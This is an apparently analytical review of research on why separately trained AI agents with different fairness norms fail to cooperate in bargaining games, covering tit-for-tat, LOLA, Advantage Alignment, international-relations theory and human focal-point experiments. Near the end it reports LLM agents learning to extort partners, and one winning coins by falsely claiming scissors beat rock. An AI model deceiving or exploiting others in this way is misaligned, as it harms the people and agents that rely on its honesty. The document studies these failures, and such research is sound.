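Punishment wouldn't have helped, because the worst player 1 can do to a partner that always chooses S is to keep choosing B. The agent needs a third kind of behaviour that it never learned in training, which is to treat the partner as a cooperator with a different plan.

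In the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game, the agent does react, but it misclassifies its partner as a defector. When the partner benefits less from the Cooperation coins and takes a Disagreement coin to make the payoffs more equal, a utilitarian agent adds the gain to the partner's debit. Once the debit passes the threshold, the agent punishes the partner by waiting, which leaves the Cooperation coin uncollected.

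In this game, pairs of tit-for-tat agents from different runs had normalised scores of 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequity-averse. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which welfare function. This is probably because cooperation fails only when the disadvantaged player is inequity-averse. If that player is utilitarian, it never takes the extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Conflicting welfare functions therefore don't always cause a breakdown in this game, whereas in Bach or Stravinsky they did under both assignments.

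A higher threshold would let the disadvantaged player take more coins before punishment begins, but it would also let a greedy partner take more, because the debit measures only what the partner gained.

Severe punishment can also turn a partial disagreement into a complete one. If player 1 always chooses B in Bach or Stravinsky and player 2 alternates, they still match in half the rounds. But if each responds to the first departure from its plan by switching permanently to the action that most limits the other's payoff, player 1 chooses B and player 2 chooses S from then on, and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues prove a general version for repeated games in which the best plans involve no randomness. For any two clashing welfare functions, some policies that are optimal in self-play eventually give both players no more than the payoff an opponent could force on them. The proof doesn't establish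 that training will find these policies.

### The contrast with social dilemmas

Cross-play mostly succeeded in the games with one cooperative outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every tested pair of LOLA policies from different runs cooperated. In the Coin Game, agents trained separately with either algorithm also typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, the 2021 paper reports that cross-play success declined mildly between agents with the same welfare function and steeply between agents with different ones.

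For the tit-for-tat agents, part of this contrast follows from the experiment's design. In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions both favour mutual cooperation, so agents trained on either one learn the same plan. The experiment confirms that differences between goals cause problems when the goals conflict, but not when they are worded differently and have the same optimum. It can't show how often real principals would choose conflicting goals.

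The prisoner's dilemma scores also depend on the baseline payoff for mutual defection, which is −3 each in the published appendix but −2 in the draft's payoff table. If the experiment used the draft's payoffs with the appendix's baseline, two permanent defectors would score 0.5 instead of 0. This mismatch wouldn't affect the LOLA result, since the plotted payoffs show the agents cooperating.

LOLA's results in the bargaining Coin Game are weak evidence that conflicting norms cause failure. Nearly all the successful runs led to egalitarian outcomes. The researchers labelled those slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian" so that they could compare two groups, but they acknowledge that the difference was small and caused little extra failure. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to pick up coins competently. The evidence from this game therefore comes almost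 entirely from the tit-for-tat agents.

A single cooperative outcome doesn't guarantee success either. In the stag hunt, both players prefer (4, 4) to everything else. But Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* that LOLA agents tend to end up at (1, 1), even with the partner they trained with, so LOLA's record in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't carry over to every game that looks easier.

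Cross-play can also fail in a social dilemma. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) tests two newer algorithms, Shaper and M-FOS, in a grid version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each averaged about 16 points an episode when paired with the same algorithm, but against each other Shaper averaged 7.3 and M-FOS 5.1. Both algorithms train agents to steer a learning partner to their own advantage, so the low scores may come from each agent trying to exploit the other rather than from a disagreement about what cooperation means. Still, real principals might use different algorithms, and the 2021 experiments paired LOLA only with LOLA and tit-for-tat only with tit-for-tat.

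### Newer tests

Later research has mostly improved the learning algorithms without repeating the 2021 test. LOLA has a known flaw: each agent treats its partner as a simple learner, which is false when both use LOLA. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose expectations about each other's learning steps are consistent. Their method can have several solutions in theory, but it tended to find similar ones from run to run. It was the only method they tested that consistently reached the fair outcome in the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it.

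That consistency could help separately trained agents, because agents that always learn the same division would not have learned conflicting ones before they meet. But Willi and colleagues measured what pairs learned together, so we don't know whether it does. Even if it does, every principal would have to use the method, including those it disadvantages.

Other studies pair different algorithms while they are still learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) pairs M-FOS with other algorithms in several games, including a version of chicken in which each player loses 100 points in a collision. Agents that keep learning can adjust to each other after they meet, so these contests provide little evidence about policies that are already fixed. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) does test finished policies, in a league where ten trained agents of each type play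 ten of every other type, but it uses the ordinary Coin Game.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that in repeated chicken, ordinary learning led to one of the two unequal equilibria in each run, but the player who gave way varied between runs. Agents from different runs could therefore clash, but the reported games were between agents that had trained together. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes 547 games between trained agents and 129 people. The researchers chose some agents for their own winnings, one for total winnings and one for low inequality, and scored the results with a measure based on Nash's product of gains. As in cross-play, the agents hadn't trained with their partners, but people can adapt during a game in ways that a fixed policy can't.

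Six searches of the preprint server arXiv found no direct replication of the 2021 experiments. The searches covered cross-play in bargaining games, opponent shaping in Bach or Stravinsky and chicken, normative disagreement, coordination between strangers in mixed-motive games, negotiation with Advantage Alignment, and fairness norms with unfamiliar partners. They did not include the wider web or news, so they could have missed a replication published elsewhere. The direct evidence so far comes from two-player games with small action sets, in which the agents know each other's rewards and one research team chose both the algorithms and the welfare functions.

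## Can agents avoid failure by accepting more than one norm?

The tit-for-tat agents in the 2021 experiments each followed one welfare function, whatever their partners did. If a partner followed a different function, the agent either ignored the mismatch or punished the partner for it. An agent with a norm-adaptive policy can instead follow different norms depending on what it has observed. A norm specifies which behaviour is acceptable, how to detect deviations and how to punish them.

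### Checking for another norm before punishing

In their 2021 paper, the researchers modified approximate tit-for-tat so that each agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of just one. The agent has a cooperative policy for each function and plays as follows:

1. It picks a function from the set, either at random or in order of preference, and cooperates according to that function.
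2. It checks whether its partner is merely following a different function in the set. If so, it doesn't punish the partner, but draws again from the set.
3. If no function in the set explains what the partner did, it treats the behaviour as possible defection and punishes it as ordinary tit-for-tat would.

The order of the last two steps helps in the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game because a utilitarian agent that also accepts the inequity-averse function can recognise a disadvantaged partner's extra coins as part of a different plan for cooperating.

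In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose both agents accept the utilitarian function, which favours B, and the inequity-averse function, which favours S. If each picks one at random, they match with probability one half, and after each mismatch both draw again with the same odds. If they recognise each other's norm after a single round, they lose one round on average. With a discount factor of 0.96, they can expect payoffs of about (2.88, 1.44), compared with (3, 1.5) from a shared coin toss.

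The redraw has to be random. If each agent adopted its partner's function, player 1 would switch from B to S as player 2 switched from S to B, and they would never match.

Searching takes longer when there are more norms to try. In a game where any two functions clashed, agents drawing evenly from four shared functions would lose about 11% of their discounted payoffs, or about 26% if they drew from ten. The researchers suggest favouring the functions that the partner is more likely to use, which helps only if the agent can guess which ones those are.

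### How much flexibility helped

In repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, pairs of agents failed to coordinate only when they accepted no welfare function in common. The other pairs came close to the efficient frontier, even if only one agent accepted more than one welfare function.

The results for the bargaining Coin Game, shown in the table as normalised scores, were less clear-cut. The original table doesn't specify which player its rows describe, so the labels here follow the order of the policy pairs in the paper.

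| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts utilitarian only | Player 2 accepts inequity-averse only | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing's score rises from 0.12 to 0.69 if player 2 becomes flexible and to 0.91 if player 1 does. Flexibility can also lower the score. Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, but only 0.69 if player 2 also accepts the inequity-averse function. A likely reason is that player 2 sometimes tries the inequity-averse plan first and takes a Disagreement coin, and its partner, which accepts only the utilitarian function, punishes it.

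### Naming the acceptable norms in advance

Agents that can communicate before they play don't need to search by trial and error. In their earlier draft, Stastny and colleagues describe a simple protocol in which each agent trains a policy for every welfare function it accepts, and then both announce which functions those are. If they accept any of the same functions, the protocol picks one of these at random and both agents follow it. If not, each agent reverts to a default policy. Conley and Chakravorti had discussed a similar lottery between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes in an asymmetric repeated prisoner's dilemma.

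The next table gives the payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky when each agent defaults to its favourite norm, which is utilitarian for player 1 and inequity-averse for player 2.

| Player 1 announces | Player 2 announces utilitarian | Player 2 announces inequity-averse | Player 2 announces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

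The draft's text gives the payoffs for failing to agree as (1.0, 0.3), but its table gives (0, 0). The discrepancy doesn't affect the incentives, because either way each player would rather accept the other's favourite than fail.

An agent never does worse, and sometimes does better, by announcing both norms than by announcing only its partner's favourite. So each agent can sensibly either insist on its own favourite or accept both.

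| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 insists | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of chicken in which accepting both is the cooperative choice. If player 2 accepts both, player 1 gets 4 by insisting and 3 by also accepting both. If player 1 accepts both, player 2 gets 2 by insisting and 1.5 by also accepting both. But if the other player insists, accepting both is better than insisting too and getting nothing. The two equilibria without randomisation therefore have payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), the same as in the original game. The players still disagree about which is better, but they now have to bargain over what to announce instead of which concert to attend.

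The problem has also become milder. In the randomised equilibrium of the new game, each agent insists with probability one third, so they fail to agree one time in nine and their expected payoffs are (2.67, 1.33). In the randomised equilibrium of the original game, the players mismatch five times in nine, so their expected payoffs are half as large, (1.33, 0.67).

A principal that must choose without knowing the other's announcement should accept both norms if it thinks the other is more than one third likely to insist. This threshold is the same for both principals. A principal that puts the chance at one half because it has no idea what to expect would therefore accept both. But if both principals are known to reason this way, each can predict that the other will accept both, which makes insisting the better choice.

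In the draft, Stastny and colleagues admit this difficulty but still find it reasonable to accept both norms, because doing so avoids the outcome that both sides like least. This is good advice for a cautious principal, since flexibility guarantees player 1 at least 2 and player 2 at least 1, while insisting guarantees neither of them anything. Principals may not take the advice, however, and an agent that could commit to being flexible only if its partner was flexible too would have a better option than either of those in the table.

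Replacing a single welfare function with a set containing it can make a player worse off if the partner is flexible. In the announcement game, when player 1 accepts both functions, player 2 loses half a point by accepting both as well. The 2021 paper claims more optimistically that the replacement makes neither player worse off, but apart from the rounds spent searching, this is true only if the partner accepts a single function.

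### Bargaining over the lottery

The protocol assumes that both agents accept an even lottery over the functions they share. But player 1 would prefer a lottery that usually selects the utilitarian function, and player 2 would prefer one that rarely does. Choosing the lottery is therefore another bargaining problem, as Stastny and colleagues note.

The same conflict affects agents that search by trial and error, because each can bias its own draws. In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 draws the utilitarian function 80% of the time, while player 2 still draws evenly. They match as quickly as before, but 80% of their agreements are now on B. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 2.88 to 3.46, and player 2's falls from 1.44 to 1.15.

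Player 2 can respond by drawing its own favourite 80% of the time. The agreements are then evenly divided again, but the agents mismatch about twice before reaching one, instead of once. Their expected payoffs are (2.76, 1.38), so both do worse than if neither had biased its draws. Player 2 would get more, 1.72, against this partner by dropping the utilitarian function. Biasing the draws is a partial form of insisting, and it is attractive for the same reason.

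An even lottery can also be inefficient. If the game had a third way to match, with payoffs of (3.2, 1.7), both players would prefer it to the (3, 1.5) they expect from a lottery between the other two. But the protocol couldn't select it unless some welfare function on both lists did. The original game doesn't have this problem, because every mixture of B and S is efficient.

### When flexibility costs nothing

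For comparison, Stastny and colleagues apply the protocol to Pure Coordination, with options A and B. An agent that accepts both options gets 1 whatever its partner announces, while an agent that accepts only A gets nothing if its partner accepts only B. Accepting both is therefore the best policy against any partner, and no partner can exploit it, because the partner would not prefer any other outcome.

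Accepting more than one norm also has no downside in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with standard payoffs, where an agent that accepts all four standard welfare functions behaves just like an agent that accepts one.

Flexibility is less safe in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. If the acceptable plans are "always B", worth (3, 2), and "always S", worth (2, 3), two flexible agents expect 2.5 each, but either can get 3 by insisting while the other stays flexible. The agents are again playing chicken. However, a principal who insists on 3 would struggle to find an impartial reason for refusing a coin toss. In the asymmetric game, a utilitarian principal for player 1 can sincerely insist on (4, 1), and the other player can't tell from the demand alone whether it reflects a principle or an attempt to get more.

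### The limit on agents that can't be exploited

An agent could try to be flexible without giving its partner a reason to insist. The equilibrium conditions limit how well this can work.

When players follow incompatible equilibrium plans, neither can get more than it would by switching to its partner's plan. So if player 1's agent follows the utilitarian plan and player 2's agent follows the inequity-averse one, player 1 gets at most 2 and player 2 at most 1.

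That is well below the efficient frontier. Players would average (2, 1) if they matched on B in a third of the rounds, matched on S in another third, and mismatched in the rest. Stastny et al. suggest that agents with some way to coordinate after they meet might reach this limit, but even they would have to lose a third of the available payoff.

The waste keeps both plans in equilibrium. Suppose player 1's agent took turns from the second round onwards if its partner insisted on S. Player 2 would then get about 1.43 by insisting and 1 by following the utilitarian plan, so it would insist. Player 1's agent would be more robust, but a partner could exploit it.

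An agent can avoid this by giving in slowly. Suppose player 1's agent chooses B until it has seen a number of mismatches, then switches to S for good. With a discount factor of 0.96, it must hold out for 17 rounds before player 2 gains nothing by insisting. By then, the players have lost half of the total discounted payoff, and each gets about 1. If the players were more patient, the agent would have to hold out for longer, because the delay deters player 2 only if it destroys half of what player 2 would gain from S. If both agents used this rule with the same delay, they would switch at the same moment and mismatch again.

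The tradeoff between exploitability and robustness therefore applies beyond any one algorithm. Any agent that reaches an efficient outcome against a partner that insists on its own preferred norm gives that partner a reason to insist. Better communication doesn't remove this tradeoff as long as each side's policy must remain part of an equilibrium.

### A stronger claim that fails

The appendix to the 2021 paper has a stronger version of the limit, in which each agent gets at most the lower of its payoffs under the two plans when the agents follow clashing plans. In Bach or Stravinsky, this would mean payoffs of at most (2, 1), regardless of which agent follows which plan.

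The proof supports only half of this. The equilibrium conditions compare player 1's payoff with what it would get by joining its partner's plan, but not with what it gets under its own plan, because that would require a different partner. The two limits are the same when each agent follows the plan that favours its own player, since the partner's plan is then the worse one for player 1, but they differ when each follows the plan that favours the other player.

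A counterexample needs only a suitable response to deviations. Consider these two plans, in which only the first deviation matters:

- **Inequity-averse plan:** both choose S. If player 2 deviates to B, both take turns from the next round, starting with B. If player 1 deviates, both go on choosing S.
- **Utilitarian plan:** both choose B. If player 1 deviates to S, both take turns from the next round, starting with B. If player 2 deviates, both go on choosing B.

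Both plans are equilibria. Under the first, player 2 would reduce its payoff from 2 to about 1.43 by deviating. Under the second, player 1 would reduce its payoff from 4 to about 2.90. The other possible deviations only make a player lose one or more rounds.

Suppose player 1's agent follows the inequity-averse plan and player 2's agent follows the utilitarian one. In the first round, player 1 chooses S and player 2 chooses B, so both get nothing. Under both plans, an agent that sees such a deviation switches to turn-taking, so the two alternate from the second round and average (2.90, 1.43), which is more than (2, 1) for both. The first round makes the result slightly inefficient, so the plans still clash in the paper's sense.

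In this arrangement, the valid limit is 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. No outcome gives both of those payoffs, so the limit rules out no outcomes. Two agents that are each too generous can therefore settle a dispute efficiently without giving anyone an incentive to start one.

### Does this explain the Coin Game scores?

In the bargaining Coin Game, the two mismatched pairings scored 0.12 and 0.92. If the rows of the table describe player 1 and the Cooperation coins favour player 1, each agent in the low-scoring pair follows the norm that favours itself, while each agent in the high-scoring pair follows the norm that favours the other player. The corrected limit is strict in the first case and loose in the second, so the scores fit it well.

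The fit depends on that reading of the table. If the rows described the disadvantaged player instead, the generous pair would have failed and the insistent pair would have succeeded. That would be hard to reconcile with how the agents work, because a utilitarian agent in the disadvantaged position doesn't take the extra coins that provoke punishment.

Even on the more plausible reading, the limit is only part of the explanation. It is the most a pair could achieve, but the generous pairs of tit-for-tat agents in Bach or Stravinsky got nothing. They had no instructions for taking turns after a mismatch. The limit also doesn't explain why the insistent pair in the Coin Game did so badly. In Bach or Stravinsky, (2, 1) is still 60% of the largest total. A score of 0.12 more likely reflects the effect of punishment.

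### Punishment without an end

The appendix also shows, in Proposition 1, how far below the limit a pair can fall. The proposition generalises the earlier example in which permanent punishment left both players with nothing. Its proof adds one instruction to each plan: if the other player ever departs from the plan, switch permanently to the action that minimises the most that player can get.

This addition doesn't affect how well the plan works when both agents follow it, because neither ever departs from it. But when agents with different plans meet, one of them eventually does something the other's plan doesn't allow, and the other starts punishing it. Unless the first agent has already started punishing, this punishment counts as a departure from its own plan, so both end up punishing forever. From then on, neither can get more than the payoff the other can hold it to.

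In the made-up prisoner's dilemma from earlier, the players disagreed over whether to aim for equality or the largest product of gains, and each earned 1 a round once permanent punishment began. If only the equilibrium conditions had constrained them, they could have earned up to (2.75, 3).

In Bach or Stravinsky, the proposition alone guarantees less damage than actually occurs. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 2 by always choosing S, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 1 by always choosing B. These are the same payoffs as in the cross-play limit. The pair actually gets (0, 0), because both players punish at once and neither plays its best response to the other's punishment.

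A developer who tests agents only with their training partners would not notice this. Since those partners never deviate, a plan with permanent punishment gets the same score as one with two rounds of punishment.

### Which norms should an agent accept?

The set of acceptable norms limits how much a partner can make an agent concede. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1's flexible agent gets at least 2 a round once it has found its partner's norm. A greedy partner can pretend to care about equality, but it gains no more than a sincere partner would under the same norm.

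The protection this gives depends on which norms are in the set. In the made-up prisoner's dilemma, player 1 could accept the largest product of gains and lose only 0.25 points a round. If it also accepted the largest total, its partner could defect in almost two rounds out of three and leave it with little more than mutual defection would. A sensible principal would probably accept the first norm and reject the second. But a partner whose principal accepted only the second would then have no norm in common with it, and the agents would fail as if neither were flexible.

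Agents also need to agree on more than the names of their norms. Two agents could both announce "egalitarian", which would count as an overlap, and still mismatch because they use different disagreement points. They could also mismatch if training found two different plans for the same welfare function.

The 2021 algorithm avoids much of this difficulty because the researchers wrote the list of welfare functions and the rule for switching between them, and gave each agent a correct model of its partner's rewards. Without that model, an agent may be unable to work out what a norm requires of its partner. If the agent doesn't know whether it or its partner is worse off, it can't tell whether the partner is taking an extra coin to reduce inequality or out of greed. The researchers propose training agents to deliberate together about principles instead of choosing from a fixed list, but they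 also point to disagreements that no list of welfare functions would cover, such as those about how the world works.

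## Is a bargaining problem harder than a social dilemma in every sense?

Two players who want to cooperate have to choose an outcome and then keep to it. In a single round of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, only the choice is difficult. Once both players expect B, a player who switches alone gets nothing, so the agreement needs no monitoring or threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see which outcome to aim for, but each is tempted to defect.

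Repetition can sustain mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if the players are patient enough. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, the players can keep to any schedule of matching choices, including turn-taking, even if they don't care about the future at all.

### The dispute in international relations

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about which task is the main obstacle to cooperation between states, which have no government above them to enforce agreements. Fearon (1998) traces the dispute in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Realist scholars held that states cooperate more easily in coordination problems, such as choosing a telecommunications standard, than in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and implied that prisoner's dilemmas were more common.

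Duncan Snidal (1985) treated the two as separate types of problem. According to Fearon, Snidal accepted that a longer future might make states care more about who benefits from a particular way of coordinating, but expected the stability of coordination to outweigh this in most cases. Stephen Krasner (1991) argued that conflicts like Bach or Stravinsky are more common than problems of cheating.

Fearon rejects the choice between these positions. A treaty on arms, trade or pollution can take many forms, and governments disagree about which is best, so they have to bargain over the terms before they can enforce them. He also points out a selection effect. Governments have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, so scholars mostly observe negotiations in which enforcement looked feasible. This makes bargaining seem the larger obstacle, so counting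 cases can't settle which problem is harder.

### Why a long future prolongs bargaining

In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals. One gives state 1 a payoff of *x* per unit of time, and the other gives it a smaller payoff, *y*. State 2 gets 1 minus state 1's payoff. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers until one gives in, and in the meantime state 1 loses *c*₁ and state 2 loses *c*₂ per unit of time. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each state its payoff from the deal. A state that defects gets a payoff of *a* per unit of time until the other detects it, after a delay Δ, and then both defect forever.

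If r is the rate at which the states discount the future, a state that gets z from the deal and would pay c without it will keep the deal as long as

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose a is 1.5, both costs are 0.1, and the deals split the total 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of one state or the other. The state with 0.4 then keeps the deal if rΔ is at most 0.37. With a discount rate of 4% a year, the states must detect cheating within about 9 years. More patient states, with a rate of 1%, have about 37 years, which makes enforcement much easier.

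Patience has the opposite effect on the time it takes to reach a deal. While state 2 holds out, it forgoes the 1 − x it could have had by giving in, and it also pays c₂. If state 1 gives in first, state 2 gains a permanent advantage worth (x − y)/r. These balance if state 1 gives in at a rate of r(1 − x + c₂)/(x − y), and a similar calculation gives the rate for state 2. Unless one side concedes immediately, the expected delay is

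(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In the example, the delay is 0.2/r, which is 5 years at a discount rate of 4% and 20 years at 1%. The delay grows without limit as r approaches zero.

The delay looks less alarming when the loss is measured by the states' own expected payoffs. Each state is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so if neither is likely to concede at the very start, each expects no more than it would get by accepting its worse deal immediately. In the example, that is 0.4 each, or 0.8 out of a possible 1, at every discount rate. The model also has equilibria in which one state concedes immediately and neither loses anything. Fearon's result therefore supports the modest conclusion that patience helps with enforcement but does not reduce the losses from bargaining.

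Patience also gives players more to bargain about, because it makes more agreements enforceable. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, but an arrangement in which one player defects in every fourth round requires about 0.77. Below that, the exploited player would do better to defect one round before its partner's next planned defection. Between 0.5 and 0.77, the players can sustain mutual cooperation but not this unequal arrangement, so a demand for it would not be credible.

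Tingley describes another way a long future can do harm. A state that expects its rival to grow stronger can't trust the rival to honour today's terms, and the more it values the future, the more reason it has to fight now.

### Agents that train together

Agents in the same training run can adjust to each other until their choices match, which removes most of the difficulty of choosing. Suppose two simple learners play single rounds of asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and each changes its probability of choosing B at a rate proportional to the possible gain. Player 1 does better with B if player 2 chooses B more than a third of the time, and player 2 does better with B if player 1 chooses B more than two thirds of the time.

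If both players start with a 50% probability of choosing B, player 1 moves towards B and player 2 moves towards S at half the speed. Player 1's probability passes two thirds before player 2's falls to one third, so player 2 starts moving towards B and both end up choosing it. If both start at 40%, player 2 moves faster and both end up choosing S. Each run ends in an efficient equilibrium, but an agent from one run would get nothing with a partner from the other. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the same learners move towards defection from every starting point.

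Experiments with language models show the same contrast. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, two copies of a small model, each trained to maximise its own reward, ended up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 point each per round. In chicken, the same kind of training avoided the crash, which is the worst outcome for both players, and every run settled on one player giving way.

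The researchers also tried the stag hunt, where 90% of runs ended with both players hunting hare, the equilibrium both like less. LOLA had a similar weakness, so joint training doesn't always solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium.

### Advantage Alignment

Advantage Alignment is a training method that tackles the enforcement problem. It builds on the idea of an action's advantage, which is how much better the agent did after taking the action than it would have expected to do on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the partner's advantage too. At time t, it weights agent 1's action by

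A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ,

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, β sets the strength of the extra term, γ is the discount factor, and the sum covers all earlier times k.

The sum is positive if the agent has been doing well and negative if it has been doing badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent did 2 points better than expected in each of two earlier rounds. It now cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 1. The weight is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (1.8 + 1.62), or about 0.54, so training reinforces cooperation despite the loss. If the agent had instead done 2 points worse than expected in both rounds, the weight would be about −2.54, and training would strongly discourage cooperation. The agent learns to help its partner when things have gone well and to stop when they have gone badly, much as tit-for-tat does.

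LOLA has a similar purpose, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted Advantage Alignment to a model with seven billion parameters. The table shows average rewards per round from three training runs, and the rewards for two greedy players and for two fully cooperative ones.

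| Game | Both greedy | Without the extra term | With the extra term | Both cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 83.5 | 111.4 | 127.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 50 |

The method is not yet reliable. In a larger set of eight runs, models still became greedy in two runs of each splitting game, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. Some of these failures were technical, because the models that did badly also began to break the required output format. When the researchers tried a model from a different family on Trust-and-Split without retuning the method, all three runs failed.

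The successful agents do enforce cooperation. A new agent trained to exploit a fixed Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split learned to cooperate with it instead. But a model can understand a game well enough to cooperate and still be exploited. A new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no Advantage Alignment training and ran at low reasoning effort, learned to win coins by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock.

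These results give little evidence about separate training. Piche and colleagues paired their learned agents by seed, the number that sets a run's random choices, so an Advantage Alignment agent played a copy of itself but never one from another run. Like LOLA, Advantage Alignment also needs a simulated partner if a principal trains an agent alone.

A closer comparison comes from Trust-and-Split, where Advantage Alignment agents also played with agents that the researchers had trained to maximise the sum of rewards. These mixed pairs earned a total of 82 points a round, compared with 83 for two copies of the Advantage Alignment agent. The change of partner barely reduced the total, as one would expect in a game with one salient way to cooperate, although the Advantage Alignment agents took the larger share.

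### A ten-cent disagreement

Strangers, like agents that trained separately, have had no chance to settle on a convention. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well a shared cue helps strangers coordinate when their interests differ slightly. Two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and got money only if they chose the same one. In the simplest version, every match paid both players $5. In the others, one player got $5 and the other got a little more, and the option they chose determined who got more.

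*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports how often two randomly chosen players would have matched. For comparison, the last column shows how often players would match in the game's randomised equilibrium, which follows from the payoffs.

| Payoffs from a match | Chose X | Expected matches | Randomised equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 64% | 50% |
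| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% | 50% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% | 50% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% | 44% |

A difference of ten cents cut expected matches from 64% to 38%, fewer than if everyone had tossed their own coin. Players who stood to gain the extra ten cents from X chose it less often than their partners did (about a quarter compared with about three quarters, if the two roles were equally common). Many people apparently tried to be accommodating and failed to match as a result, much as the generous tit-for-tat agents did in 2021. With larger differences, most players in both roles chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches.

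Each player risked $5 over a ten-cent disagreement. Small stakes don't seem to explain the failure. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) repeated the experiment with payoffs from a tenth to three times the original amounts. Higher stakes led to more coordination on the labelled option when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

In another version, Crawford and colleagues asked people to imagine trying to meet a stranger at one of two Chicago skyscrapers. With equal payoffs, 90% chose the Sears Tower, which implies that 82% of pairs would meet. When one player would get $100 and the other $101, only 60% chose the Sears Tower, which implies that at most 52% of pairs would meet if there were equal numbers in each role.

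Some cues still work when players' interests conflict much more. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Cooper and others in which each player got 600 points at their own favourite equilibrium and 200 at the other's. When both players chose simultaneously, pairs reached one player's favourite 19% of the time. When that player chose first, the figure rose to 62%, even though the other player couldn't see the choice. A cue about who should get their way may work better than a cue about which option is more prominent.

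These experiments show that a conflict of interest makes choosing harder than in a pure coordination problem. They don't compare bargaining with a social dilemma, so they can't show by themselves which is harder.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also have to choose among a continuous range of efficient equilibria. Fearon acknowledges that this makes the game a bargaining problem in the most basic sense, but finds it hard to see the players' moves as a process of bargaining. Extortion strategies offer one way to see them like that.

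William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). They showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can fix a relationship between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. With the payoffs used so far, one such player cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects.

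In the long run, this agent cooperates 0.8 times as often as its partner. Each time a player cooperates, it loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. If the partner cooperates in a share y of the rounds, the agent gains 2y − 0.8y = 1.2y over mutual defection, and the partner gains 1.6y − y = 0.6y. The agent always gains twice as much as its partner, and the partner does best by cooperating every time.

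| The agent's partner | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | −2 | −2 |
| Uses the same extortion strategy | −2 | −2 |

The first row shows an efficient but unequal agreement. An agent that rewarded cooperation less often could demand more, up to the point where its partner gains nothing. But a tit-for-tat partner demands equal treatment, and the two demands are compatible only if neither player gains anything. Each unrewarded act of cooperation leads to retaliation, and eventually both defect in every round. The same happens when two extortionists meet.

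An extortion strategy works as a commitment, like the bet that Schelling's buyer makes with a third party. An extorting agent would earn more by always defecting against a partner that always cooperates, so its threat depends on the partner believing that the agent will not change its behaviour.

Learning agents can find such strategies without being told about them. Lu and colleagues reported that M-FOS, their method for steering a partner's learning, learned to extort in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* describes a language model trained in a similar way, which adjusted only after it had seen its partner learn from several games. The model earned 3.96 points a round while its partner earned 0.10. It cooperated often at first, then much less. It held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, then reduced its own cooperation further.

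That is more than extortion can achieve. The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so it accepted terms that no competent bargainer would. The result arose partly because the partner failed to defend itself, and it depends on the partner still learning. In chicken, the same method produced a clearer case of hard bargaining. The trained model secured its preferred equilibrium and earned 2.98 to its partner's 1.01, whereas two ordinary learners averaged 2 each across runs.

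### The difficulty that remains

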